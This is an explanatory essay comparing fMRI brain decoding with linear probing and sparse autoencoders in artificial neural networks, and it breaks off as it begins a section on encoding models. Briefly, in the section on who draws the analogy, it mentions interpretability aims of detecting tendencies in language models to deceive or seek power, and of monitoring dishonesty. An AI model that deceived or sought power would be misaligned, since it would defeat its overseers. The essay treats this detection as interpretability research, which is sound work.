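# Brain-imaging decoding and the interpretability of artificial neural networks: how far the analogy holds

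## How brain decoding and neural network probing work

Brain decoding uses statistical models to infer, from a recording of a person's brain activity, what that person is seeing, hearing or imagining. Many studies record the activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation. Probing applies a similar method to artificial neural networks. A researcher stores the numbers a network computes while processing an input, then trains a model to predict from those numbers some property of the input, such as the topic of a sentence. Both methods use a decoder, a model that predicts a label or feature from measured activity. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside artificial networks, call a decoder a probe.

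People in both fields now use one practice to explain, promote or criticise the other. Whether they are right to depends a good deal on the details, starting with what each practice measures.

### What the scanner and the network supply

An fMRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to them, and the scanner can register the change because oxygenated and deoxygenated blood behave differently in a magnetic field. This blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal lags behind the neural activity by several seconds. At each time point, a scan yields a list of numbers, one for each voxel, a small box of brain tissue. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, used voxels 3 mm on a side, each containing very many neurons,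 and took a new set of values every two seconds.

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. The activations of one layer form a vector, an ordered list that can also be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The transformer, the design behind current language models, first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to its input vectors. Some image networks also work this way. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) write this step as x → x + r(x), where r(x) is the update. In a transformer, the running total passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream, where probes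 are often attached.

### Two gratings and the visual cortex

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), a philosophical critique of decoding, introduces the method with a hypothetical experiment. Participants look at two gratings (fields of parallel stripes) with different tilts, and the researcher asks whether the activity in their visual cortex differs enough to tell which one they saw. Kamitani and Tong had already run a very similar experiment with four participants, so their numbers can illustrate the method.

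First, participants lay in the scanner and looked at a grating tilted at either 45 or 135 degrees. Each trial lasted 16 seconds, and each participant did six runs (unbroken stretches of scanning) of 16 trials, for a total of 96 trials with known labels. The stripes flashed on and off and shifted position at random, so that no point on the screen was reliably light for one tilt and dark for the other. Kamitani and Tong shifted the scanner's time series by four seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow, then averaged each voxel's signal over the trial to get one vector per trial.

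The researcher next chooses a region, such as primary visual cortex (V1), which lies at the back of the brain and is the first part of the cortex to process visual input. Kamitani and Tong used a separate mapping session to locate V1, then kept the 200 voxels that responded most strongly to a patch of flickering random dots. The dots had no orientation, so choosing voxels this way could not inflate the decoder's accuracy.

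With 200 voxels, each trial is a point in a 200-dimensional space. A linear classifier uses a flat boundary to separate the 45-degree trials from the 135-degree trials. It multiplies each voxel's value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and predicts the orientation from the sign of the total. Training means finding weights and a bias that classify the labelled trials correctly. Kamitani and Tong used a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, and report that other linear methods could give similar results.

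A two-voxel example shows why the pattern matters. Suppose 45-degree gratings tend to give the values (0.6, 0.2) and 135-degree gratings the values (0.2, 0.6). The average is 0.4 in both cases, so a researcher who averages over the region finds no difference. Weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of 0 give a total of 0.4 for the 45-degree grating and −0.4 for the 135-degree grating, so the sign identifies the tilt. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) uses the pattern across many voxels in this way, instead of their average.

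The last step is to test the classifier on new trials, because a classifier with 200 weights and fewer than 100 training trials can fit its training data very well without having found anything general. In cross-validation, the researcher trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Kamitani and Tong left out one whole run at a time because they had scaled each voxel's values relative to its average over the run, so two trials from the same run were not independent. If the mean test accuracy is reliably above chance (50% for two labels), the patterns for the two gratings differ.

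They did differ, even though a voxel is far larger than the columns of V1 cells that respond most to a given tilt. In one version of the experiment, a separate grating appeared in each half of the visual field. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, and decoding from 200 voxels in V1 and the neighbouring area V2 of one hemisphere was correct in 96.1% of cases for the grating on the opposite side, against 54.9% for the grating on the same side. Eye movements would have affected both hemispheres alike, so they cannot explain the result.

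Kamitani and Tong then applied a decoder trained on single gratings to brain activity from participants who saw both gratings overlaid and paid attention to one of them. The picture was the same whichever grating they attended to, yet with 800 voxels from several visual areas the decoder identified the attended tilt in close to 80% of trials, which is why the paper's title refers to "subjective contents".

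### A language model layer and labelled sentences

The same steps work on a language model. Suppose a researcher has a thousand sentences, half about sport and half about cooking. She feeds them to the model one by one and stores the residual-stream vector after a chosen layer, such as layer 15. She usually takes the vector at the last token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can contain information from the whole sentence.

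Choosing a layer in a network corresponds to choosing a region in the brain. Since every layer is easy to access, researchers often train a classifier at each one. *LPASS* (2025), on finding security flaws in computer code, describes this as the typical arrangement. Training works the same way as in brain decoding, and the researcher holds back some of the sentences for testing. A network produces the same activations each time it receives the same sentence, so repeating a sentence adds no information, and new test cases have to be new sentences. Sentences from the same article should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, for the same reason that brain-decoding studies leave out whole runs. Otherwise, the probe may score well by picking up peculiarities of the article unrelated to the property being tested.

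In both laboratories the finished decoder is one line of arithmetic:

**predicted label = sign(w·x + b)**

The vector x holds the measurements, which are voxel values in brain decoding and activations in network probing. The vector w holds the weights, w·x is the sum of the products, and b is the bias. If w·x + b is positive, the predicted label is "45 degrees" or "sport". If it is negative, the label is "135 degrees" or "cooking".

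Decoders for more than two labels use the same method, with one weighted sum per label. Alain and Bengio write theirs as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's vector, W has one row of weights per label, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. With two labels, the decoder chooses the first when (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) is above zero, which is the formula above with the difference of the two rows as its weights. Kamitani and Tong computed a weighted sum for each of eight tilts and chose the tilt with the largest total. Their decoder's typical error ranged from 17.9 to 31.2 degrees across the four participants, compared with 52.8 for guessing.

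Probes can also predict grammatical properties. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) gives as its typical example a small classifier that reads the vectors of BERT, an early transformer language model, and predicts each word's part of speech. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the general scheme. The original model f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is its vector at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. Probing accuracy therefore depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model and its training data, so a figure such as 88% is not a fact about the model alone.

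Researchers in both fields give much the same reason for using linear decoders when more flexible ones exist. A linear decoder tests whether information is already in a form that a weighted sum can use. Kamitani and Tong tried their linear decoder on the pixels of the gratings themselves, and it failed, because no weighted sum of pixel brightness gives the tilt when the stripes shift at random. A flexible nonlinear decoder could have built its own tilt detector from the pixels, so its success on brain data would have reflected the decoder's abilities rather than the brain's. Alain and Bengio start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which a later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer before it. Yet linear probes do better with depth. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell from 99%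 at the input to 31% at the last block they tested. Since the later layers cannot hold more information, the probe must improve because more of that information is in a form that a weighted sum can use.

Neither brain decoding nor neural network probing shows that the brain or the network uses the information the decoder finds. Many researchers infer at least that the activity pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum and reject it.

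### Where the two practices come from

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) is usually treated as the start of fMRI decoding, although it used correlations rather than a trained classifier. The researchers showed six people pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns. They split each person's twelve runs into odd and even ones and tested whether, for example, the even-run activity pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. These comparisons identified the right category 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy fell only to 94%.

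That second figure was the important one at the time. Earlier work had found an area that responds most to faces and another that responds most to places, and some neuroscientists took such areas to be specialised modules. Haxby and colleagues argued instead that weak responses across a wide stretch of cortex carry information too. The more general lesson, which outlived this dispute, was that researchers can analyse fMRI responses as patterns and decode them. Haxby later named this as the paper's first contribution in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

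Later studies used trained classifiers. In *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, Cox and Savoy (2003) trained linear discriminants and support vector machines separately for each person to tell apart ten kinds of object from 20 seconds of data. The classifiers did as well on sessions more than a week later as on the session they were trained on. Kamitani and Tong then decoded the tilt of an edge instead of the kind of object. By 2006, when the review *Beyond mind-reading* appeared, researchers were using pattern analysis to study questions ranging from visual perception to memory search.

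Network probing is about a decade younger than brain decoding. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language software then assigned to words. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal states of a translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without being given any explicit grammar. The same year, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, and separately Adi and colleagues, probed vectors for whole sentences, while Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers and introduced the name "probes". They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which measure it without changing it.

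Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) write in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that training a model to probe a system's internal representations "originated in neuroscience". They cite Cox and Savoy, Kamitani and Tong, and a 2008 study by Mitchell and colleagues for neuroscience, and the probing papers of 2016 for machine learning. Neuroscience did come first, but there is less evidence that probing was derived from it. The related work that Alain and Bengio review all comes from machine learning, and their comparison of probes to thermometers does not draw on brain imaging. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, notes that machine learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience tools without meaning to borrow them, and early probing looks like a case of this. If so, the two methods are alike because they address similar problems, in which researchers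 have many numbers and a few labels and want to know whether the numbers contain information about the labels.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

The best-known version of the analogy comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he says the field aims to create the analogue of a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" for the most advanced models that would be very likely to find flaws, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it the way a doctor might scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again.

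This wording describes a goal that Amodei expects interpretability to reach within five to ten years. It refers to a hospital diagnostic scan, which mostly shows anatomy. An fMRI study of whether someone is lying would be closer to what he wants to detect, but that use of fMRI is much less well established than scanning for a tumour. Amodei also has a different tool in mind from probes. His essay is mostly about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions from a large set, and about the circuits that connect those directions.

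Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, borrow both terms and procedure from neuroimaging. They call their basic method linear artificial tomography and each application of it a scan. The method has three steps, "similar to neuroimaging methodologies": design a stimulus and task, collect neural activity, and construct a linear model. To find a direction for a concept, they show a language model texts that contain more or less of it, each inside a prompt that asks how much of the concept the text contains. To find a direction for a process such as honesty, they compare a prompt that requires it with a reference prompt that does not. Brain researchers use similar contrasts to locate a function, for instance by comparing responses to faces with responses to objects.

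Researchers often fit the linear model without labels. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes taking the differences between activation vectors and applying principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. A supervised linear probe can be used instead. Working without labels avoids the annotators' biases, but it doesn't establish which end of the direction means more of the concept, or whether the largest variation is related to the concept at all.

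Zou and colleagues borrow a view of thinking from neuroscience as well as a procedure. They contrast a "Sherringtonian" view, in which thinking results from connections between individual neurons, with a "Hopfieldian" view, in which it results from patterns across populations of neurons. They read most interpretability research as following the first view and their own as following the second. Their practical aim is to monitor and change traits such as dishonesty in models.

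Others use the comparison to pass on warnings. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers should borrow neuroscientists' methods and also learn from their mistakes. They equate decoding models with probes, and point out that encoding models, which predict activity from features of the stimulus, are common in brain research but comparatively rare in work on networks. Ivanova (also a senior author on the 2024 paper), Hewitt and Zaslavsky similarly argue that researchers should say what they want to learn from a probe before they decide how to build it.

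Neuroscientists have moved into research on artificial networks along with their methods. Amodei invites them to join, arguing that data from artificial networks are much easier to collect than data from brains. An essay in The Transmitter reports that they have responded enthusiastically, bringing their analyses of single-neuron responses and population patterns, as well as experiments that silence parts of a circuit. But it argues that these tools have a poor record on complex systems, including brains, and that network researchers who adopt them will inherit their failures.

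There is little dispute that the statistical methods of brain decoding also apply to neural networks, but researchers disagree about which parts of a network correspond to which parts of a brain-imaging study. In 2020 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and connection by connection. Under that approach, an artificial unit corresponds to a nerve cell rather than a voxel. A layer is one of several possible counterparts of a brain region, and it is unclear what should count as a second subject, since every copy of a model is identical.

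| Brain decoding | Network probing | Is the pairing disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Probe | No. He and colleagues treat them as two names for one tool. |
| Label of the trial (45° or 135°) | Label of the sentence (sport or cooking) | No. |
| Held-out runs | Held-out sentences | No, provided that related sentences stay on one side of the split. |
| Stimulus | Prompt | Partly. A prompt can also contain the task, as in the scans of Zou and colleagues. |
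| Voxel | Activation | Yes. A voxel pools the blood supply of very many neurons, while an activation is a single computed number. |
| Region | Layer | Yes. A region is a place in the brain and a layer is a step in a calculation. He and colleagues also count single units and attention heads (parts of a layer) among a network's components. |
| Subject | Model | Yes. Brains differ from person to person, while copies of a model do not. A separately trained network is the nearer match for a second person. |

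## What a scanner measures and what a network exposes

A decoder can take either voxel values or activations as input. A voxel value reflects the brain's electrical signals only indirectly, through a magnetic measurement of changes in blood flow, and each step loses detail. An activation is the number the network itself computes and uses in its next step, so a researcher can record it without losing detail, though she may still not know what it represents.

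### From neurons to voxels

Neurons communicate mainly through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. The blood response that a scanner records, called the BOLD signal, is far slower. In a healthy brain, it dips very slightly for a second or two, peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, and takes roughly another ten seconds to settle, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. The signal is also imprecise in space. A common type of BOLD scan is biased towards the large veins near the brain's surface, which, as *Initial experiences with Direct Imaging of Neuronal Activity (DIANA) in humans* points out, lie far from the active neurons.

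The BOLD signal also reflects neural activity other than spikes. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reviews experiments that recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys during scanning. The electrodes picked up spikes, which are a cell's output, and slower local field potentials, which mostly reflect the input to cells and the processing within the area. Field potentials predicted the BOLD signal somewhat better than spikes did. In some cases, spiking stopped altogether while the field potentials and the blood response stayed strong. An area can therefore look active in a scan while sending no output to other areas. Excitation and inhibition can also rise together, which uses energy and draws in blood but leaves the area's output about the same. Logothetis argues that better scanners are unlikely to remove these limits, because the limits come from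 the way neural circuits work.

*Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* (2026) links fMRI fluctuations at rest to inhibitory interneurons, cells that damp the activity of their neighbours. The researchers implanted bundles of fine wires in five macaques, with the tips of each bundle inside about one cubic millimetre. They recorded 157 neurons during scanning, between 13 and 44 per animal, in a volume that holds tens of thousands.

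Estimates of how many neurons a voxel contains vary widely. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* estimates roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025) gives 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres, while *Causal Discovery for fMRI data* (2023) gives around a million for one of 8 cubic millimetres. At these densities, a voxel 3 mm on a side, the size Kamitani and Tong used, would contain between 430,000 and 3.4 million neurons, all represented by a single number.

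### How much data one person can give

Kamitani and Tong had 96 labelled trials per participant. The Natural Scenes Dataset, which many recent decoding studies use, has far more. Eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs, over 22,000 to 30,000 trials and 30 to 40 sessions. The scanner had a strong magnet (7 tesla) and recorded 1.8 mm voxels every 1.6 seconds. Each photograph was shown for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, so 30,000 trials took about 33 hours. According to *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, the sessions were spread over a year.

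At that pace, the blood response to one photograph peaks when the next is already on the screen. Researchers fit a statistical model to separate the overlapping responses and estimate one value per voxel for each trial. They also average repeated trials, because the same photograph gives a different reading each time. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, averaging three readings cuts it by a factor of √3, or about 42%. The design allowed at most three readings per photograph. The plan was for all eight people to see the same 1,000 photographs three times each, but some left early, and only 515 photographs were seen three times by everyone.

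Even this much data is small by machine-learning standards. *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* used data from the four people who completed every trial. Each person's data covered between 12,682 and 15,724 voxels in the visual areas and 8,859 different training photographs, so a linear decoder would have more weights than training photographs.

### Why decoders can read tilt from coarse voxels

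In V1, cells that prefer the same tilt are grouped in columns that run through the thickness of the cortex. *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis* gives their diameter in primates as roughly half a millimetre. Ritchie and colleagues give a scale of about 2 mm for humans and 1 mm for monkeys, which may describe the distance over which the full range of tilts repeats. If columns are half a millimetre wide, the face of a 3 mm voxel covers about 36 of them. Those columns would include every tilt, so the voxel's total response should be nearly the same for any grating, yet Kamitani and Tong's decoder almost always identified the tilt correctly. Ritchie and colleagues call it something of a mystery that such decoding works at all and set out three rival explanations.

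One explanation is uneven sampling. Suppose that 19 of a voxel's 36 columns prefer 45 degrees and 17 prefer 135, and that a column gives a signal of 1 for its preferred tilt and 0.5 for the other. The voxel's total is 27.5 for the 45-degree grating and 26.5 for the 135-degree one. A difference of under 4% is useless by itself, but a classifier can combine many such small biases across hundreds of voxels. On this account, the decoder recovers information at a finer scale than the voxels, which researchers have called hyperacuity. The argument for it is mostly anatomical, because the columns exist and a grid of voxels laid over them at random is bound to include some voxels with more columns of one preference than the other. It is harder to establish whether such small imbalances remain detectable despite noise and the pooling of blood in shared veins.

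A second explanation relies on the map of the visual field in V1, where neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points of cortex. If cells respond a little more to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze, a grating that rises to the right will produce extra activity in the parts of the map for the upper right and lower left of the scene. A grating with the opposite tilt will produce extra activity in the parts for the upper left and lower right. These differences extend over many voxels, so the decoder does not need to detect individual columns.

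There is good evidence for tilt preferences at this broad scale. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022) found them in responses to photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. A similar finding about motion also supports the idea. Ritchie and colleagues report that fMRI decoders read the direction of movement better from V1 than from MT, even though most cells in MT encode direction. Fewer than half of V1's cells are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. A broad response bias present in V1 but absent from MT appears to explain the result.

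The remaining explanation is that the difference comes from the stimulus. Experimenters show a grating inside a window, and the pattern of light and dark where the stripes meet the window's edge depends on their tilt. Activity in voxels that respond to that edge would then differ between the two gratings even if no voxel preferred a particular tilt. Changing the window would test this explanation, because the voxels' apparent preferences should change too. The explanation is probably incomplete, since broad tilt preferences also appear with photographs, which contain no grating cut off by a window.

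More than one of these explanations could be true, and the decoder's accuracy would be the same in each case. A linear classifier uses any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can detect. Kamitani and Tong's result therefore shows that voxel patterns in V1 and V2 vary with tilt, but not whether that variation comes from the columns.

### Face identity in single neurons and in fMRI

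Orientation decoding succeeded even though the size of the voxels suggested it should fail, but fMRI decoding can also miss information that neurons carry. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared the same kind of decoder on neurons and on voxels in the macaque face patches, several small areas of temporal cortex that respond to faces. The comparison was possible because earlier electrode recordings had shown what individual cells there encode. Both neurons and voxels carried information about the angle from which a face was seen. Neurons in the forward patches also carried strong information about whose face it was, which the fMRI decoder could not find.

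Dubois's doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), describes an earlier version of the study in more detail. The neuron data came from three monkeys, recorded over about four years. Two other monkeys were scanned while they looked at photographs of four men, each from five viewpoints, in blocks of 24 seconds. (The published study used five men, according to Discover's *Single unit recordings reveal limitations of fMRI MVPA*.) The conditions favoured fMRI, with voxels only 1 mm on a side and an iron-based contrast agent that earlier work had found to raise contrast relative to noise about threefold.

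A linear support vector machine decoded viewpoint from fMRI above chance in all three patches and both animals. It made the same mistakes as a decoder trained on neurons, such as confusing left and right profiles in a patch called AL. In AM, the patch furthest forward, 159 neurons were enough to identify the men almost perfectly. The fMRI decoder could not identify them significantly above chance from AM, even with 95 voxels in one monkey and 116 in the other. At 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, that is something like five million neurons. In one monkey, a decoder did identify one man from other patches, but Dubois attributes this to that man's photographs being brighter than the rest.

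He then looked for the cause of the failure and found a difference in how the cells were arranged. In AL, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoint but not the same identity. When cells with different preferences are intermingled, every voxel contains much the same mixture, so its total response hardly changes from one man's face to the next. Scanner noise could not explain the failure. It was generally worse towards the front of the brain, but AM in one monkey had a signal-to-noise ratio similar to that of the other monkey's patches further back, where viewpoint decoding worked. A sparse code, in which only a few cells respond strongly to any one face, could not explain it either, because in AL identity was no sparser than viewpoint.

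The neurons and the scans came from different animals, which is the study's weak point. Dubois checked this as far as he could with 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, and those neurons also carried information about identity. If he is right about clustering, an fMRI decoder's success depends partly on how cells are arranged in a brain area, which may have little to do with how strongly the area encodes the property.

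### What a network makes available

Researchers who study artificial networks face none of these obstacles. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, lists six advantages he has over neuroscientists, though he admits that he knows little about neuroscience. He can record every neuron in a network for millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. He also has the weights, which are the strengths of all the connections. Tracing a brain's wiring doesn't show anatomists how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits.

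Image networks apply the same small detectors at every position in the picture, so they have far fewer distinct neurons to study than a brain does. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early stages of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compared with around 150 million neurons in human V1. He can also build a stimulus for a chosen neuron by starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the neuron responds strongly. Anything that appears in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron respond more, although the constraints that keep such images legible can affect what appears. A researcher can also easily silence a neuron or set it to any value.

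The last advantage he lists is that everyone can study the same model. The neuron he and his colleagues call 4c:447 detects cars in every copy of the standard InceptionV1. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and nobody else can examine it.

The face-patch study would have benefited from these advantages. Its electrodes could record only two or three neurons at a time, so Dubois had to combine 159 neurons from different sessions and animals, then compare them with scans of other monkeys. In a network, a single run would give the value of every unit for every photograph. Units with similar preferences would not need to be neighbours, because a probe gives each unit its own weight.

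Some of these advantages are weaker for language models. Text comes in discrete tokens, so a researcher cannot adjust a sentence gradually to strengthen a response, as she can with the pixels of an image. Laboratories can share a model only if its developer releases the weights. The basic advantage remains that the recording is complete and exact.

A complete recording still has to be interpreted. When neuroscientists applied their usual analyses to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe every transistor, they failed to discover how it worked. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares studying a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. A compiled program contains everything a machine needs to run it, but lacks the names and comments that explained what each variable was for.

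### More concepts than units

A single unit in an artificial neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling each unit with one concept is not enough to name what the network represents. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

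For example, a layer with two units can represent three concepts using the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a concept's direction and adding the products measures how strongly that concept is present. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If the network sets negative readings to zero, only A remains. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still identifies the right two concepts, but at half strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and the network detects none of them.

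Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for text because most sentences are unrelated to most topics. It also works better in larger layers. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so a layer can hold many more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere with each other.

This complicates the claim that networks have no noise. Repeating an input gives the same activations, but the reading for B in the example still drops from 0 to −0.5 when A appears, even though B hasn't changed. A single unit's value is also ambiguous, since −0.5 on the first unit could come from B or C. In this respect, the unit somewhat resembles a voxel that mixes cells with different preferences. But a voxel's total can't be separated back into its parts, whereas someone who knows the three directions can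 work out which concepts are present, as long as there aren't too many.

A researcher with labelled examples can find one such direction with a probe. Sparse autoencoders are for finding directions that nobody has labelled. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder first computes a long list of feature values f, then uses them to rebuild the vector:

**f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)**

**x̂ = W₂f + b₂**

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is a learned direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature value, plus a constant. The list f is usually much longer than x. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

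**‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|**

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features. In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could describe concept B as a mixture of two features that line up with the units, or as a single feature that points along B. The second description has a smaller penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the concepts' own directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common.

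The reconstruction is never exact. A heavier penalty gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but increases the error. Researchers commonly report the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for, but even a high share can leave a substantial error. If an autoencoder accounts for 90% of the variance, its error vector is about 32% as long as the activation's typical distance from its average, since √0.1 is about 0.32. A second test replaces x with x̂ in the model and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. This can reveal losses that barely affect the share of variance, because the model may rely heavily on a direction that varies little.

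Researchers who look only at an autoencoder's features miss whatever is in its reconstruction error, so they lose some information despite having full access to the network. But they can calculate the error exactly for every input and keep it for study, which fMRI researchers cannot do for the activity that their voxels average away. Even a small error doesn't prove that the features are the units the model computes with, and autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from networks with random weights.

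### One vector for a sentence

Researchers also choose to discard much of a network's activity. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, a 20-token sentence produces about 2.6 million numbers. A probe attached to one token at one layer uses 4,096 of them, or one in 640. Many of the others are redundant, because each layer builds on the one before. Still, a property the model computes at one token may be hard to find at another, and a property that is easy to read in a middle layer may no longer be easy to read in the last.

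Averaging over tokens loses information in a way closer to what a voxel does. If every word has a fixed vector, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average despite their different meanings. Later layers adjust each token's vector to its context, so the two sentences' averages can differ there, but averaging still mixes what the model computed at separate positions.

Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, reduced both the brain data and the network data. They used scans of eight adults reading 384 sentences and compressed each scan from about 200,000 voxels to 256 numbers. For each sentence, they took one vector from BERT's final layer, at a special token added to the start. They then trained linear decoders to predict the BERT vector from the compressed scan. Averaging BERT's vectors over all the tokens gave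 similar results.

Gauthier and Levy's most surprising finding was that the decoders did better when they first trained BERT further on text with its words shuffled within each paragraph, which weakens a model's representation of syntax. The brain's response to a sentence may contain less fine syntactic detail than BERT's, or fMRI may not register that detail. Gauthier and Levy think their results suggest limits on how much fine syntax can be decoded from fMRI, and the face-patch study makes such limits plausible.

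### What a failed decoder means

When an fMRI decoder fails, the information may be absent from the region. It may also be present in cells too intermingled for a voxel to separate, or in spikes too brief for the blood response to follow. There may also have been too few trials to overcome the noise. A researcher who has only the scans usually cannot tell which explanation is correct. Dubois could, because he had recordings of the neurons. Discover's account of his study draws the general lesson that failing to find evidence of something does not show that it is absent.

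A failed probe of a network rules out more than a failed brain decoder does, because scanner noise, blood flow and the layout of cells cannot explain the failure. The researcher can also run another hundred thousand sentences if she suspects she had too little data, and try every layer and token if she suspects she chose the wrong one. The main remaining explanation is the form of the information. A linear probe can miss something that the network encodes nonlinearly, just as Kamitani and Tong's linear decoder failed on raw pixels. A more flexible probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network.

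A negative result from a network is substantial evidence if the search was thorough, but a cursory search provides little more evidence than a negative result from a scanner. A probe that fails on averaged vectors from one layer, for example, covers only a small part of the available activations. Unlike a researcher with scanner data, the network researcher can go back and examine the rest.

### Moving a decoder to another brain or another network

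Olah's point about shared models holds only while people use the same one. Brain researchers face the problem of transferring results with every new participant, because cortex folds differently in each person. Even after software has matched the anatomy, voxel 500 in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Cox and Savoy therefore trained a separate classifier for each person.

Hyperalignment is a way around this. Two people look at the same images, which gives two tables of responses, X₁ and X₂, with one row per image and one column per voxel. If the tables have the same number of columns, the researcher looks for a rotation R (possibly including a reflection) that minimizes ‖X₁R − X₂‖². A rotation changes the axes but preserves the distances between responses, so images that produced similar patterns in the first person still have similar patterns afterwards. A decoder trained on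 the second person's data can then be tried on the first person's rotated data.

The method needs stimuli that both people have seen, and these are scarce. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the great majority of the photographs each person saw were shown to nobody else. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2025) presents a way to convert one person's patterns into another's without common images, even between laboratories with different scanners.

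Time causes a milder version of the same problem. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (2023) reports gradual change in V1 across the sessions of the Natural Scenes Dataset. Cox and Savoy's classifiers still worked after more than a week, so drift doesn't necessarily ruin a decoder quickly, but a year-long study has to allow for it.

A probe works unchanged on an exact copy of a network. If the developer trains the network further, the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) may represent the same concept in a slightly different direction. The old probe may keep working for a while, much as a brain decoder can survive some drift, but the only way to know is to test it on labelled examples. A separately trained network is more like a second person. Its units come in a different order and its layers may have a different width, so the label 4c:447 does not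 identify the same unit in it.

The usual remedy is to run the labelled sentences through the new model and fit a new probe. This takes little effort, since any number of models can process the same sentences, but it tests less than hyperalignment does. If two separately fitted probes both detect sport, each network has the information in linear form, but the two may arrange it differently. To test whether they arrange it alike, the researcher has to follow the hyperalignment procedure, matching the two activation spaces using sentences unrelated to the probe's task and then applying the first network's probe to the second without refitting it.

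## Decoders, encoders and what their weights mean

A researcher with recorded activity and labelled stimuli can fit a decoder, which predicts the labels from the activity, or an encoding model, which predicts the activity from the labels. Confusing the two can lead the researcher to look for a concept in the wrong voxels, or along the wrong direction in a network's activation space.

### The two directions

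Ivanova and colleagues define decoding and encoding with the same two tables. X holds the activations that a set of stimuli evokes in a brain region or a network layer. Y holds features of the stimuli, such as topic or part of speech, which the researcher defines independently of the brain or network.

**decoder: X → Y**

**encoding model: Y → X**

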